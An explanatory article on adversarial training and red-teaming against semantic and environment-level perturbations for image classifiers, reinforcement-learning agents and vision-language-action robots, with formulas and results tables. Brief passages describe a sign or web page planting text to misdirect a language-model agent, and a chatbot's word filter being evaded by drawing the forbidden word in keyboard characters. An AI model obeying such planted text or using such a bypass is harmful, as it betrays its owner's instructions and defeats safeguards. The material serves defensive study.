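# Adversarial training against semantic perturbations and environment-level attacks

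## What separates a pixel attack from a semantic or environment-level attack?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models more reliable by searching, during training, for inputs on which the model fails and teaching the model from them. Researchers developed it on image classifiers (programs that assign a picture to a category) and against one narrow kind of hostile input, a photograph with added noise too faint for a person to notice. Robots, driving systems and software agents face other problems, such as a change in the light, a box left in a corridor, another driver behaving strangely, or a web page with text written to mislead the program reading it. Whether adversarial training helps with these problems depends a good deal on what the attacker changes.

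### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use this broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and observe that much of the literature uses a narrower one, in which the input is a slightly altered version of one the model handles correctly. The narrower definition grew out of a 2013 study in which Szegedy and colleagues altered images that a leading classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier changed its answer, even though a person would typically see no difference between the images. Later work kept small alterations as its standard case.

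A norm bound is the usual way to define "small" precisely. An image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, commonly ranging from 0 to 255. The attacker adds a second list, the perturbation δ, and a norm measures its size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the L0 norm is the number of values changed. Under an L-infinity bound of ε = 8, every value in the image can change at once by up to 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Checking this bound doesn't require knowing what the image shows.

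A norm bound is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the target model. That knowledge matters as much as the size of the change. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places a range of "gray-box" cases between them, such as an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its parameters.

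Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image and y its correct label, both drawn from a distribution D, θ is the network's parameters, L is the loss, which grows as the answer gets worse, and S is the set of perturbations available to the attacker. The inner maximisation is an attack that holds the network fixed and searches S for the perturbation that raises the loss most. In practice the search starts from a random point inside the bound, computes for each pixel the direction that increases the loss, takes a small step that way, trims any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed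 images, which adjusts θ to reduce the loss. The old perturbations may then no longer be the worst ones, so the search begins again on the next batch.

If the loss is small for every δ in S, no attack within S can fool the network, but the search cannot prove that it has found the worst δ. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence, but not proof, that gradient methods will not find a much worse δ. Robustness also depends on how much the attacker knows about the network. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, their network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack and 64% against attackers without direct access to it.

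The larger limitation is that the guarantee covers only perturbations in S, the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues defined S by an L-infinity bound and named fuller notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for future work.

### Agents, observations and states

A classifier gives one answer and is finished. An agent acts, and its action affects what it meets next. The survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, sets out the standard vocabulary. The state is the full situation of the world at a given moment. The observation is what reaches the agent's sensors, which is often much less. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks an action from its observation. The action and the environment's dynamics (friction, the weight of objects, how doors open) together produce the next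 state, and the agent collects a reward. The return adds up the rewards over a whole episode, generally with later ones counting for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

Reinforcement learning is training a policy to make the expected return as large as possible.

Pixel attacks carry over to agents with little modification. The attacker replaces the observation x with a false one, x′, and the agent takes the action π(x′) instead of π(x). *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) points out that any attack on a classifier also works on a policy with a discrete set of actions. Such a policy is a classifier because it picks one action from a list.

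### Four places to attack a delivery robot

Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying a parcel down an office corridor. A pixel attacker adds noise to each camera frame before it reaches the network. A norm bound limits the noise, so a guard watching the same video feed would see an ordinary corridor while the robot brakes for an obstacle that is not there. The attacker has to write into the image stream while the robot is driving, and also needs the network's internals, a similar network to practise on, or repeated chances to query the real one (typically fewer than 1,000 queries for recent methods against classifiers, according to NIST). Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, considers such low-level access rarely possible. Other drivers, for example, can influence what a self-driving car's camera sees, but they cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or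 make a building disappear.

A tinted film over the robot's lens changes the whole image by a single rule, as do rotation, blur and a shift in hue. A few numbers, such as an angle or a blur radius, determine what happens to every pixel. These changes are huge when measured by a norm. Adding 40 to every pixel value only brightens the picture, but the L-infinity size of the change is 40, five times the bound of 8 used above. Sliding an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a human eye but, as Gilmer and colleagues note, a large one for most images under any Lp norm. A whole-image transformation is legitimate if it preserves the content, so that a person looking at the frame would still see a clear corridor with a door at the end.

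The attacker needs access to the lens or the image settings, or no special access if the system accepts images from outside. The attacker may not need much expertise either. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without running any optimisation.

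Someone with a key to the building can change the scene instead of the video feed. They could leave a trolley in the corridor, block the usual route with a partition, wet the floor so that the wheels slip, or turn the camera to a new angle. Researchers have to decide for themselves which of these changes to allow. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, give each scene parameter, such as camera position or weather, a permitted range. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, stay closer to what a saboteur could do by hand. Their attacker alters only the initial state. The altered state must be reachable from the normal start and lie within a "semantic distance" that the experimenter defines for the domain. In their domain, Overcooked, a game in which two characters cook and serve soup, placing an onion or a dish on an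 empty counter, or onions in an empty pot, counts as one unit of distance, and the limit is three units.

Just three misplaced items brought some agents' scores close to zero. Wang and Liu used the policy's gradients to choose the placements, so their attacker has white-box knowledge even though it never tampers with the sensors. But items placed at random also lowered scores considerably in all six kitchen layouts. The agent is therefore at risk from attackers who know nothing about the network, and even from ordinary clutter, since people leave things on counters all the time.

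The attacker can also be another agent in the corridor. A second robot or a pedestrian can move in a way that makes the delivery robot stall, without touching it or breaking the building's rules. An opponent trained to do this against a particular victim is called an adversarial policy. Gleave gives it roughly the same actions as the victim, so any change it causes in the victim's observations is physically possible. The attacker can also use text. If a language model plans the robot's route and reads signs, a sheet of paper saying that deliveries now go to the basement may be enough to misdirect it. Hostile text on a web page can do the same to a browsing agent. Because the owner's instruction still stands, the sheet is an attack rather than a new order. The attacker must be present or able to place text where the agent will read it. Knowledge of the victim, or a copy to practise against,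 helps the attacker find what works.

These cases differ in whether the change is semantic and in whether it alters the observation or the environment, and a semantic change need not alter the environment. A brightness filter is semantic, because anyone can describe it in a word and the corridor is still the same corridor, but it acts on the observation, as pixel noise does. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalize this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, where the agent acts on the false observation but the environment moves on from the true state. If the robot steers correctly despite the filter, the filter has no further effect. A trolley across the corridor changes the state. Even if the robot sees it perfectly, it has to go round, through places it would not otherwise have visited, and everything later in the episode differs.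 The survey by Schott and colleagues draws the same line between altered observations, which affect the future only by changing the agent's decision, and altered dynamics, which affect it whatever the agent decides.

Zhang and colleagues give a toy example with three states. An attacker who falsifies the observations reduces the normally optimal policy's total reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns some reward, because it ignores its observations. Ignoring observations would not protect an agent against a change to the environment itself, such as a trolley in its path.

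Physical changes to a scene can act on a robot's observations or on its state. Dimming a lamp or tilting a camera affects the robot's behaviour only by changing what it sees. The black and white stickers that researchers have put on road signs to mislead classifiers also work through what is seen, whereas a wet floor acts directly on the robot's wheels.

### Keeping the task unchanged

For agents the min-max problem keeps its shape, with return in place of loss and altered environments in place of perturbed images. In simplified form:

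$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{e\,\in\,\mathcal{E}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{return of policy } \pi \text{ in environment } e\big]$$

The effect of training now depends on E, the set of environments that the attacker may produce. If E is very small, the agent learns little. Schott and colleagues warn in their survey that if E is very large, the agent has to cope with every conceivable environment at once and ends up choosing its actions uniformly at random.

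For images, the boundary was supposed to be whether a person could see the change. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that nobody could tell from the original, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers accept the visible changes. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can push it over, which is easier than adding a subtle pattern and works in any light. The pirates meet a looser condition, which is that the content survives. For an agent, the equivalent is that the task stays the same. A delivery robot, for example, would still have to bring the parcel to the same door, and a competent one still could.

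Both halves of that condition are hard to put into a formula. A program can check a norm bound by subtracting one image from the other and comparing the size of the difference with ε, but checking whether the task has changed requires someone to specify what the task is. In an example from NIST, a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word may comply when the user draws the word with keyboard characters. NIST puts the semantic distance between the two prompts at precisely zero, although a count of altered characters would be large.

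Hand-made measures such as the three-item limit in Overcooked avoid this problem by setting a rule, so they are only as good as the rule chosen. For the delivery robot, a count of boxes rates one box jammed against the door as a milder attack than three along the corridor wall, even though the one box ends the delivery and the three hardly matter. The toppled stop sign raises a different problem. Cars should still stop at the junction, so the task has not changed, but a car that relies on reading the sign has nothing left to read. Whether the attack is fair depends on what else the car could be expected to use, such as a map.

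The most direct attempt to write "still solvable" as mathematics comes from Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivating case is a narrow bridge. In open ground an attacker can blot out nearly all of the agent's observation and the agent will recover. The same attack on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, even with unlimited training, and if there is no other way across, the agent has nothing to learn from. No fixed size of perturbation suits both places. They therefore limit the damage and let the size vary. An attack ξ is permissible in state s, for action a, if

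$$Q^{*}_{\xi}(s,a)\;\ge\; Q^{*}_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(Q^{*}_{\text{normal}}(s,a)-Q^{*}_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

where Q* is the return that the best possible policy could expect from that point on: under the attack ξ, under the worst attack available, and with no attack. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap must remain within reach. If a delivery is worth 100 in normal conditions and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.5 admits only attacks that leave at least 60 achievable. In a small grid world with a generous limit on attacks, a standard worst-case method produced an agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while the version with α = 0.3 reached it.

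The formula uses Q*, which describes perfect play. Training is still trying to find Q*, so outside toy problems Schott and colleagues have to train a second network to estimate how much return an attack of a given strength would leave. They also have to limit the attacks, because "worst attack" is meaningless without a limit, and they set it with a distance measure. An altered world can satisfy the inequality even if no robot would ever encounter it.

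## How are environments that defeat a trained agent found?

With pixel noise, the search for inputs that defeat an agent follows the gradient of the loss. Driving simulators seldom provide a gradient. A simulator takes settings such as camera height and weather, runs for several minutes and returns a score, and there is usually no way to compute how the score would change if the camera sat slightly higher. The attacker therefore has to pick settings, run an episode, check the score and repeat, and methods differ mainly in how they pick the settings.

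### SADA

Hamdi and colleagues wrote this search down in a general form, which they call a semantic adversarial diagnostic attack, or SADA. A short list of numbers μ, each within its permitted range, describes the environment. The agent A plays an episode in the environment E_μ, and its rewards add up to a score Q:

$$Q(A,E_\mu)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,\qquad \text{and } \mu \text{ defeats the agent if } Q(A,E_\mu)\le \varepsilon$$

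Here ε is a threshold on the score, not a limit on pixel changes as before. They tested three agents. The first was YOLOv3, a program that finds and names objects in pictures. It was tested on a single rendered object in a street scene with eight parameters, including the camera's distance and angle and the direction of the light. Its score was its confidence in the correct class, and ε was 0.3. The second was a driving policy that steered a car in CARLA, an open-source city simulator. Its score was the share of five routes that it completed, and ε was 0.6, so a car that completed three of the five still counted as defeated. The third was a racing drone, on tracks whose shape depended on three, four or five movable anchor points. Its score was the share of gates it passed, and ε was 0.7.

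The search starts with plain random sampling. Hamdi and colleagues drew environments uniformly from the permitted ranges and ran the agent in each, using 20,000 renderings for every object class and 1,000 samples for the driving and drone tasks. A filter called the inducer then kept the 100 environments with the lowest scores. These became the training data for a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks with opposed aims. The discriminator D learns to tell the 100 kept environments from invented ones, while the generator G learns to invent environments that D cannot tell apart from them:

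$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim S}\big[\log D(\mu)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

S is the kept set, z is the generator's random noise input, and D(μ) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that μ came from S. This stage takes little compute because it runs no episodes. Afterwards, the generator can turn fresh noise into any number of new environments, most of which should defeat the agent.

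Boosting repeats the cycle with a better pool of environments. The agent plays in environments the generator proposed, and the results join the original random samples. The inducer again picks the 100 environments where the agent did worst, and a new generator trains on those. Hamdi and colleagues wanted to add half as many proposals as there were original samples. Running that many new episodes would have taken too much computation, so they ran a fifth of them and counted each one five times.

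They then drew a few hundred environments from each method and measured the attack fooling rate, the percentage that defeated the agent.

| Task | Random | Gaussian-process regression | Generator | Generator with boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, average of 12 classes | 45.7% | 45.3% | 74.5% | 80.5% |
| Driving straight | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Driving with one turn | 18% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
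| Driving between two random points | 48% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Drone track, five anchors | 16% | 44% | 86% | 92% |

The driving results look the most dramatic, but I would not read much into them as evidence for the generator.

The driving environment had only three parameters (camera height, camera pitch and weather), and Gaussian-process regression, a standard curve-fitting method, did as well as the generator after learning to predict scores from the same random episodes. The generator did better where there was more to vary, as on the five-anchor tracks. The fooling rates also don't account for the effort of the search. In the random pool for driving straight, 10.6% of the samples had already defeated the car, or about 106 failures in 1,000, which would be enough for anyone who only wanted a list of failures.

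A generator is more useful for showing what the failures have in common. Weather affected the driving policy least, while small changes in the camera's height or pitch disrupted it, which suggests that the same policy could fail in a differently shaped car. YOLOv3 had trouble with objects seen from above, at the front or rear. When Hamdi and colleagues photographed a toy car on a desk from an angle the search had found, the detector gave it the same wrong label as the rendered car.

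The drone failed on very sharp turns. Tracks with three anchors cannot bend that sharply, so there the generator placed the gates very close together instead. Some of these tracks may be too hard for any pilot, but the threshold counts every low score as a failure, whatever the reason. Some generators try to avoid this problem by using regret as the reward, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best achievable one. SADA attacks fixed agents and never retrains them, so its results don't show whether training on the failures would help.

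### What each kind of search costs

Running episodes takes most of the time. At the 15 minutes that Hamdi and colleagues give for one driving data point, 1,000 samples take 250 hours on a single machine. Random sampling can spread this work over many machines because no episode depends on another. It also measures how often the agent fails under ordinary variation, which no other method does. However, it is slow to find rare failures. If 8% of environments defeat the agent, a failure turns up about every 13 episodes, but if only one in 10,000 does, finding one takes more than three months on average on a single machine, at 15 minutes per episode.

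*ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a modest improvement for robot arms, in which a first round of sampling reveals the boundary between success and failure and a second round concentrates on it. One of the danger zones it identifies is heavy objects with low friction. The 500 trials planned on a real arm are meant to test whether the boundary found in simulation holds there quantitatively or only qualitatively.

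Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the most promising setting to try next. Each choice depends on the previous result, so the episodes have to run in sequence. Hamdi and colleagues ran it for 10,000 steps on the detector, where it reached 56.1%, but left it out of the driving and drone tests because it required too much computation. The comparison slightly disadvantages Bayesian optimisation, since the generator's pool had used 20,000 renderings per class.

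Evolutionary search tests environments in batches. The usual choice, CMA-ES, keeps a Gaussian distribution over the environment parameters, samples a small batch from it, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the environments where the agent did worst. It needs only the agent's scores, and the episodes within a batch can run in parallel. But it tends to converge on one weakness and return many versions of the same failure.

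Gradients are much cheaper where they exist. If the renderer is differentiable, meaning that it can report how each pixel would respond to a small change in the scene, the chain rule links the model's loss to the scene parameters:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \mu}$$

One pass through the model and the renderer then shows which direction to change each parameter. This suits a single image x, and attacks on three-dimensional shapes have used it. For an agent, the gradient would also have to pass through the physics and every action in the episode. The attacker also needs access to the model's internals, as in the Overcooked attack.

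A learned generator such as SADA's takes a lot of computation to train but very little to produce each environment afterwards. This works well against a fixed agent, but during adversarial training the agent keeps changing, so the scores used to train the generator go out of date and new episodes have to be run.

Language models and vision-language models can reduce the number of robot episodes a search needs by suggesting which changes to try. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) deforms objects until a robot can no longer handle them. A vision-language model picks the points at which to push or pull the surface, and a gradient-free search decides how far. In grasping tests, the model's points led to severe failure in fewer iterations than points picked by people, but with hinged or jointed objects, the hand-picked points caused near-complete failure immediately. *Predictive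 Red Teaming* (2025) runs no robot episodes during the search. It uses the policy's training data and a text description of a change to predict how the policy will cope with that change, so its results depend on the accuracy of the prediction.

### How much search adds to random variation

Recent work has concentrated on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared random changes with changes found by search over the same ranges, so it gives the cleanest measurement of what search adds. It used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and varied one thing at a time: the orientation of an object (three parameters), a light source (four), or the position on the table of an ordinary picture such as a barcode (two). The search used CMA-ES, with 10 samples in each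 of 50 iterations. Its objective rewarded movements that differed from the robot's normal ones and added a large bonus if the task failed, because a robot can move differently and still succeed.

The table gives average failure rates, with the random figure first and the searched figure second.

| Robot model | No change | Object rotated | Lighting | Picture on table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% / 83% | 38% / 63% | 33% / 71% |
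| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% / 68% | 26% / 48% | 21% / 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% / 88% | 12.5% / 34.5% | 14.3% / 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35% / 86% | 5% / 12% | 12% / 46% |

Random lighting made almost no difference to π0.5, the strongest of the four on unaltered tasks, and even the worst lighting had little effect. A badly placed picture raised its failure rate from 4% to 46%, while a randomly placed one raised it only to 12%. The bad settings occupy a small part of the range. When Liu and colleagues widened tenfold the distribution of rotations that CMA-ES had found for one group of tasks, π0.5's failure rate fell from 98% to 18%, the same rate as for random rotations.

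The rotation figures call for more caution because objects could take any orientation, including lying on their side, and some of the resulting scenes may be much harder, or impossible, for any robot.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, tried to exclude impossible scenes. They varied 25 parameters at once, covering object positions, camera, lighting and table colour, and ran the robot four times in each scene. A scene counted only if the robot both failed and succeeded at least once. If a change made the scene no longer match the instruction, for instance by moving a bowl away from the plate it was supposed to be next to, a solver moved the objects back by the smallest distance that made the scene match again.

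With 3,200 runs, enough for 800 scenes, uniform random sampling found no qualifying scenes for the model π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5 (averages over three trials). Few scenes qualified because, with 25 parameters varied over their full ranges, the robots failed every time in most scenes. Random sampling close to the normal settings produced little variety and few failures from the two stronger models.

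CMA-ES found hundreds of qualifying scenes, but they clustered around a few configurations. Zhao and colleagues propose adding an archive to CMA-ES. Their method sorts scenes by the robot network's internal activity at the first step, and rewards the search for filling parts of the archive that hold few failures. This produced more varied scenes for all three models, and more scenes for π0.5. Before any retraining, the archive method's held-out scenes were harder than the others for π0.5 but easier for π0-FAST. π0.5 succeeded in 77% of attempts in scenes from random sampling, 55% in those from CMA-ES and 38% in those from the archive method. The corresponding figures for π0-FAST were 29%, 28% and 55%.

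A robot can also complete its task and do damage on the way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, searched for unsafe behaviour by adding one hazardous object to a normal scene. They recorded where the arm travels and grips in ordinary runs and put the object there. If nothing unsafe happened, they moved it from its position p_k towards x*, the relevant point on the arm's latest path:

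$$p_{k+1}=p_k+\alpha\,\frac{x^{*}-p_k}{\lVert x^{*}-p_k\rVert}$$

The step α was one centimetre, halved whenever the new position was physically impossible. Within ten iterations, the search triggered the intended unsafe behaviour in 64.9% of cases for OpenVLA and 95.5% for π0.5; the other four models fell in between. The more capable models generally did worse, perhaps because a robot that reliably carries out its task also reliably reaches the hazard.

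Part of the 95.5% comes from repetition, since each scene gets several chances to produce an unsafe event and the search stops at the first one. When Zhang and colleagues ran the finished scenes on π0.5 again, a single attempt triggered the unsafe behaviour 59.3% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the starting positions before any refinement. For that model, most of the effect came from initially placing the object in the arm's way. Tests on a real arm were consistent with this. The robot grasped a knife placed on the target object, or knocked over cups placed along the arm's path, in more than 80% of trials, though there were only ten trials per task.

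### Changing the instruction

The instructions given to a robot are also part of its environment, and a language model is well suited to searching for ones that make it fail. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a brief task label, such as "turn off light", and asked it for challenging instructions. In each round GPT-4o wrote five sets of instructions, and the researchers kept the most varied set. They tested the robot on these instructions and added the ones it failed to carry out to the next prompt as examples.

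On CALVIN, a benchmark of 27 simulated tasks, the success rate of a policy called 3D-Diffuser fell from about 90% to 67% when GPT-4o rephrased the benchmark's instructions without feedback from the robot. It fell to 53% when GPT-4o used that feedback to refine the instructions. On a second benchmark, RLBench, success fell from 79% to 3% without any refinement. Karnik and colleagues suspect that RLBench's template-like training instructions caused the larger drop. Because the 3% result required only ordinary variation in wording, a user could encounter the same failure early in normal use.

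Hand-designed changes expose serious failures in several newer benchmarks. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot told to pick up the salad dressing reached for the bottle's usual place even when the bottle was no longer there, and it made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) replaced the goal in the instruction, models continued with the original task. In *LangGap* (2026), success ranged from 0% to 80% across tasks when the instruction named a different object, and was 0% on every task when it named a different target.

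These tests change the task, so they are not semantic perturbations in the sense used here, but they affect how to interpret the results of a search over wording. A robot that ignores its instructions will pass every rephrasing test because it does the same thing whatever the words are.

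## Why does training against pixel noise not carry over to semantic changes?

Most adversarial training uses pixel noise under a norm bound. The resulting robustness seldom extends fully to semantic changes such as a brighter screen or a tilted camera, and researchers have offered three explanations. First, a semantic change may be too large in pixel terms to fall inside the bound. Second, robustness to one kind of change may come at the expense of robustness to another. Third, training against fine-grained noise may make a network more sensitive to changes that vary slowly across the image. If only the first explanation is correct, pixel training should have no effect on robustness to semantic changes, but if either of the others is correct, it could reduce that robustness.

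### How far apart two similar pictures can be

SA-DDQN, a training method for game-playing agents described below, limits each pixel's change to 1/255 on a 0–1 scale, which is one level on the 0–255 scale. Adding 20 levels to every pixel makes the screen only slightly brighter, but the change is 20 times the bound.

Movement produces even larger distances. In a frame of 84 by 84 pixels, black on the left and white on the right, shifting the edge sideways by one pixel changes one column of 84 pixels by the full 255 levels and leaves the other 6,972 pixels the same. Under the L-infinity norm, this is 255 times the bound. Both changes also far exceed the permitted noise under the L2 norm. The largest noise within the bound, one level in every pixel, has a length of √7056 = 84. The brighter screen is 20 × 84 = 1,680 away from the original, and the shifted edge is 255 × √84, or about 2,337, away.

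Raising the bound does not easily fix this. A bound of 20 includes the brighter screen, but also every pattern in which each pixel changes independently by up to 20. Training concentrates on the worst of these patterns, which need not resemble a change of lighting. Covering the shifted edge would require a bound of 255, which admits every possible picture, including pictures of something else.

Training against pixel noise gives no guarantee against semantic changes because they alter pixels by more than the training bound allows. A network may still handle these changes correctly, since networks often cope with inputs unlike any in their training.

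### Testing image classifiers on unforeseen attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) measured how much robustness carries over from one attack to another. Kang and colleagues trained 48 image classifiers on ImageNet-100, a 100-class set of photographs, each against one of eight attacks. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, then tests a model on six attacks that its training should not have included. L1 is another pixel-norm attack, which limits the sum of all the changes. JPEG alters the compressed form of the image, and Elastic warps the image smoothly. Fog, Snow and Gabor lay fog, snowflakes or a striped texture over it. The attacker optimises each distortion. In Snow, for instance, the attacker tunes the intensity and direction of the flakes, and light snow tuned this way did more damage than heavy random snow.

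The attacks differ in strength, so a raw accuracy would be hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues compare each model with the best accuracy that direct training against the same attack achieves, over six distortion sizes:

$$\text{UAR}=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the model at size }\varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy from training on that attack at size }\varepsilon_k}$$

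A score of 50 means the model has half the accuracy that direct training would have given. The last column of the table averages this score over the six unforeseen attacks. The bounds are on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L-infinity noise | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
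| L-infinity, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Pixel training did carry over in part. L-infinity training with a bound of 4 tripled the mean score from 14.0, and L2 training raised it more, to 50.7. Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems harsh given these gains, although models trained directly on a single attack score above 80 on it, and often above 90.

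The mean somewhat overstates the transfer to semantic changes, because it includes L1 noise, which is not semantic, and JPEG, which is only loosely so. But L2 training also helped substantially against Elastic, Snow and Gabor, which look nothing like pixel noise. Fog was the only one of the six attacks against which it did not help much.

The results for larger bounds suggest that the size of semantic changes is not the whole explanation. As the L-infinity bound grew from 4 to 32, the mean score fell from 42.3 to 31.8. The score against L-infinity noise rose, so a test using only that noise would have missed the decline. If semantic changes defeated these models only because they were too large, a larger bound should have protected against more of them. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, but that cannot be the main reason, since the L2 model with the lowest accuracy on unaltered images,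 68.3%, still scored 50.5. Kang and colleagues think that training with large L-infinity bounds fits the network closely to that one kind of distortion.

Measured robustness also depends on the size of the distortion. A model trained on L2 noise appeared to withstand small elastic warps but failed on large ones, so testing only one small size would have suggested that the robustness carried over completely.

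Training without adversarial examples can also raise the score. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations, raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its accuracy on unaltered images from 94.2% to 95.1%. L2 training raised the score much more but lowered accuracy by about ten points.

More recent papers test defences on unfamiliar inputs but add little about semantic attacks. *Generalist++* (2025) tests adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10-C and similar sets of small images degraded by, for example, brightness changes or frosted-glass blur. Its training method did better than the other adversarial methods, which shows that the choice of method matters. The comparison does not show how much pixel training improves on ordinary training, because it covers only adversarially trained models. The degradations are also fixed in advance, so they are easier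 to withstand than an attack that searches for the worst one.

*AMRM-Pure* (2026) studies purification, in which a second network cleans the image before it reaches the classifier. The strongest version, tuned on L-infinity noise, kept 65.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L1 attacks and 73.57% under L2 attacks. These are good results against attacks not used in tuning, but both attacks are still defined by pixel norms, and a defence that resists them can still fail when the image is rotated.

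### When robustness to one change costs robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied a case in which pixel training could do harm, because the two kinds of robustness depend on different features. They used a simple statistical model in place of real pictures. The correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, x₀, and a large number d of weak ones:

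$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

Each weak feature is almost pure noise, with a slight average shift towards the correct label, but their sum is informative. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, the shift η is 0.02. The sum averages 200 in the direction of the correct label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

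L-infinity noise can destroy this signal. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η = 0.04 moves their sum by 400, from an average of 200 on the right side to 200 on the wrong side. The same attack changes x₀ by at most 0.04, and x₀ would have to move by more than 1 to change sign. A classifier trained against L-infinity noise therefore learns to rely on x₀. But an attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can use all of it on x₀, turning +1 into −1. Spread over the weak features, the same budget would move their sum by only 2, compared with its average of 200.

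Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can withstand both attacks. Any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/2, which is no better than always giving the same answer. This is because the attacks make the two classes look identical. An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 may be a +1 example after the L-infinity attack or a −1 example after the L1 attack, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases.

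A similar result holds for L-infinity noise combined with small rotations and shifts. Here the features form a grid, like pixels, and the attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. A classifier can resist this by ignoring every position x₀ might occupy, but then it has only the weak features left, which noise can override. If it relies on x₀ instead, the attacker can hide x₀ among the other features. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N, so the conflict is nearly complete when N is large.

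Real pictures are more complex than this model, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge, and the conflict was much milder in their experiments. On CIFAR10, an ordinarily trained network had 5.9% accuracy when the attacker could choose the worst combination of a rotation up to 30 degrees and a shift up to three pixels. A network trained on L-infinity noise had about 9% accuracy against the same attack, compared with 71.0% against the noise. Training on noise therefore gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts, but it did no harm. A network trained on rotations and shifts was about 83% accurate against them and 0% accurate against noise.

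Tramèr and Boneh then trained one network on both noise and rotations, using whichever attack was worse for each image. It classified 65.7% of test images correctly when the attacker could choose either one. Without any conflict between the two, accuracy would have been at most 71.0%, so combining them lowered it by about five points. This suggests that pixel training failed on rotations mainly because it never included any, not because the two kinds of robustness are incompatible.

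Even the five points may be partly due to the training procedure. Rotating a CIFAR10 picture leaves black areas at its corners, and Tramèr and Boneh point out that a simple rule could send pictures with black corners to the rotation-trained network and all others to the noise-trained one. This would achieve the best possible average over the two attacks, but the jointly trained network did not learn to do it. That network also classified every attacked training picture correctly, which suggests memorisation.

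Combined attacks are harder to defend against. When the attacker applied part of the rotation and part of the noise to the same picture, the joint network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

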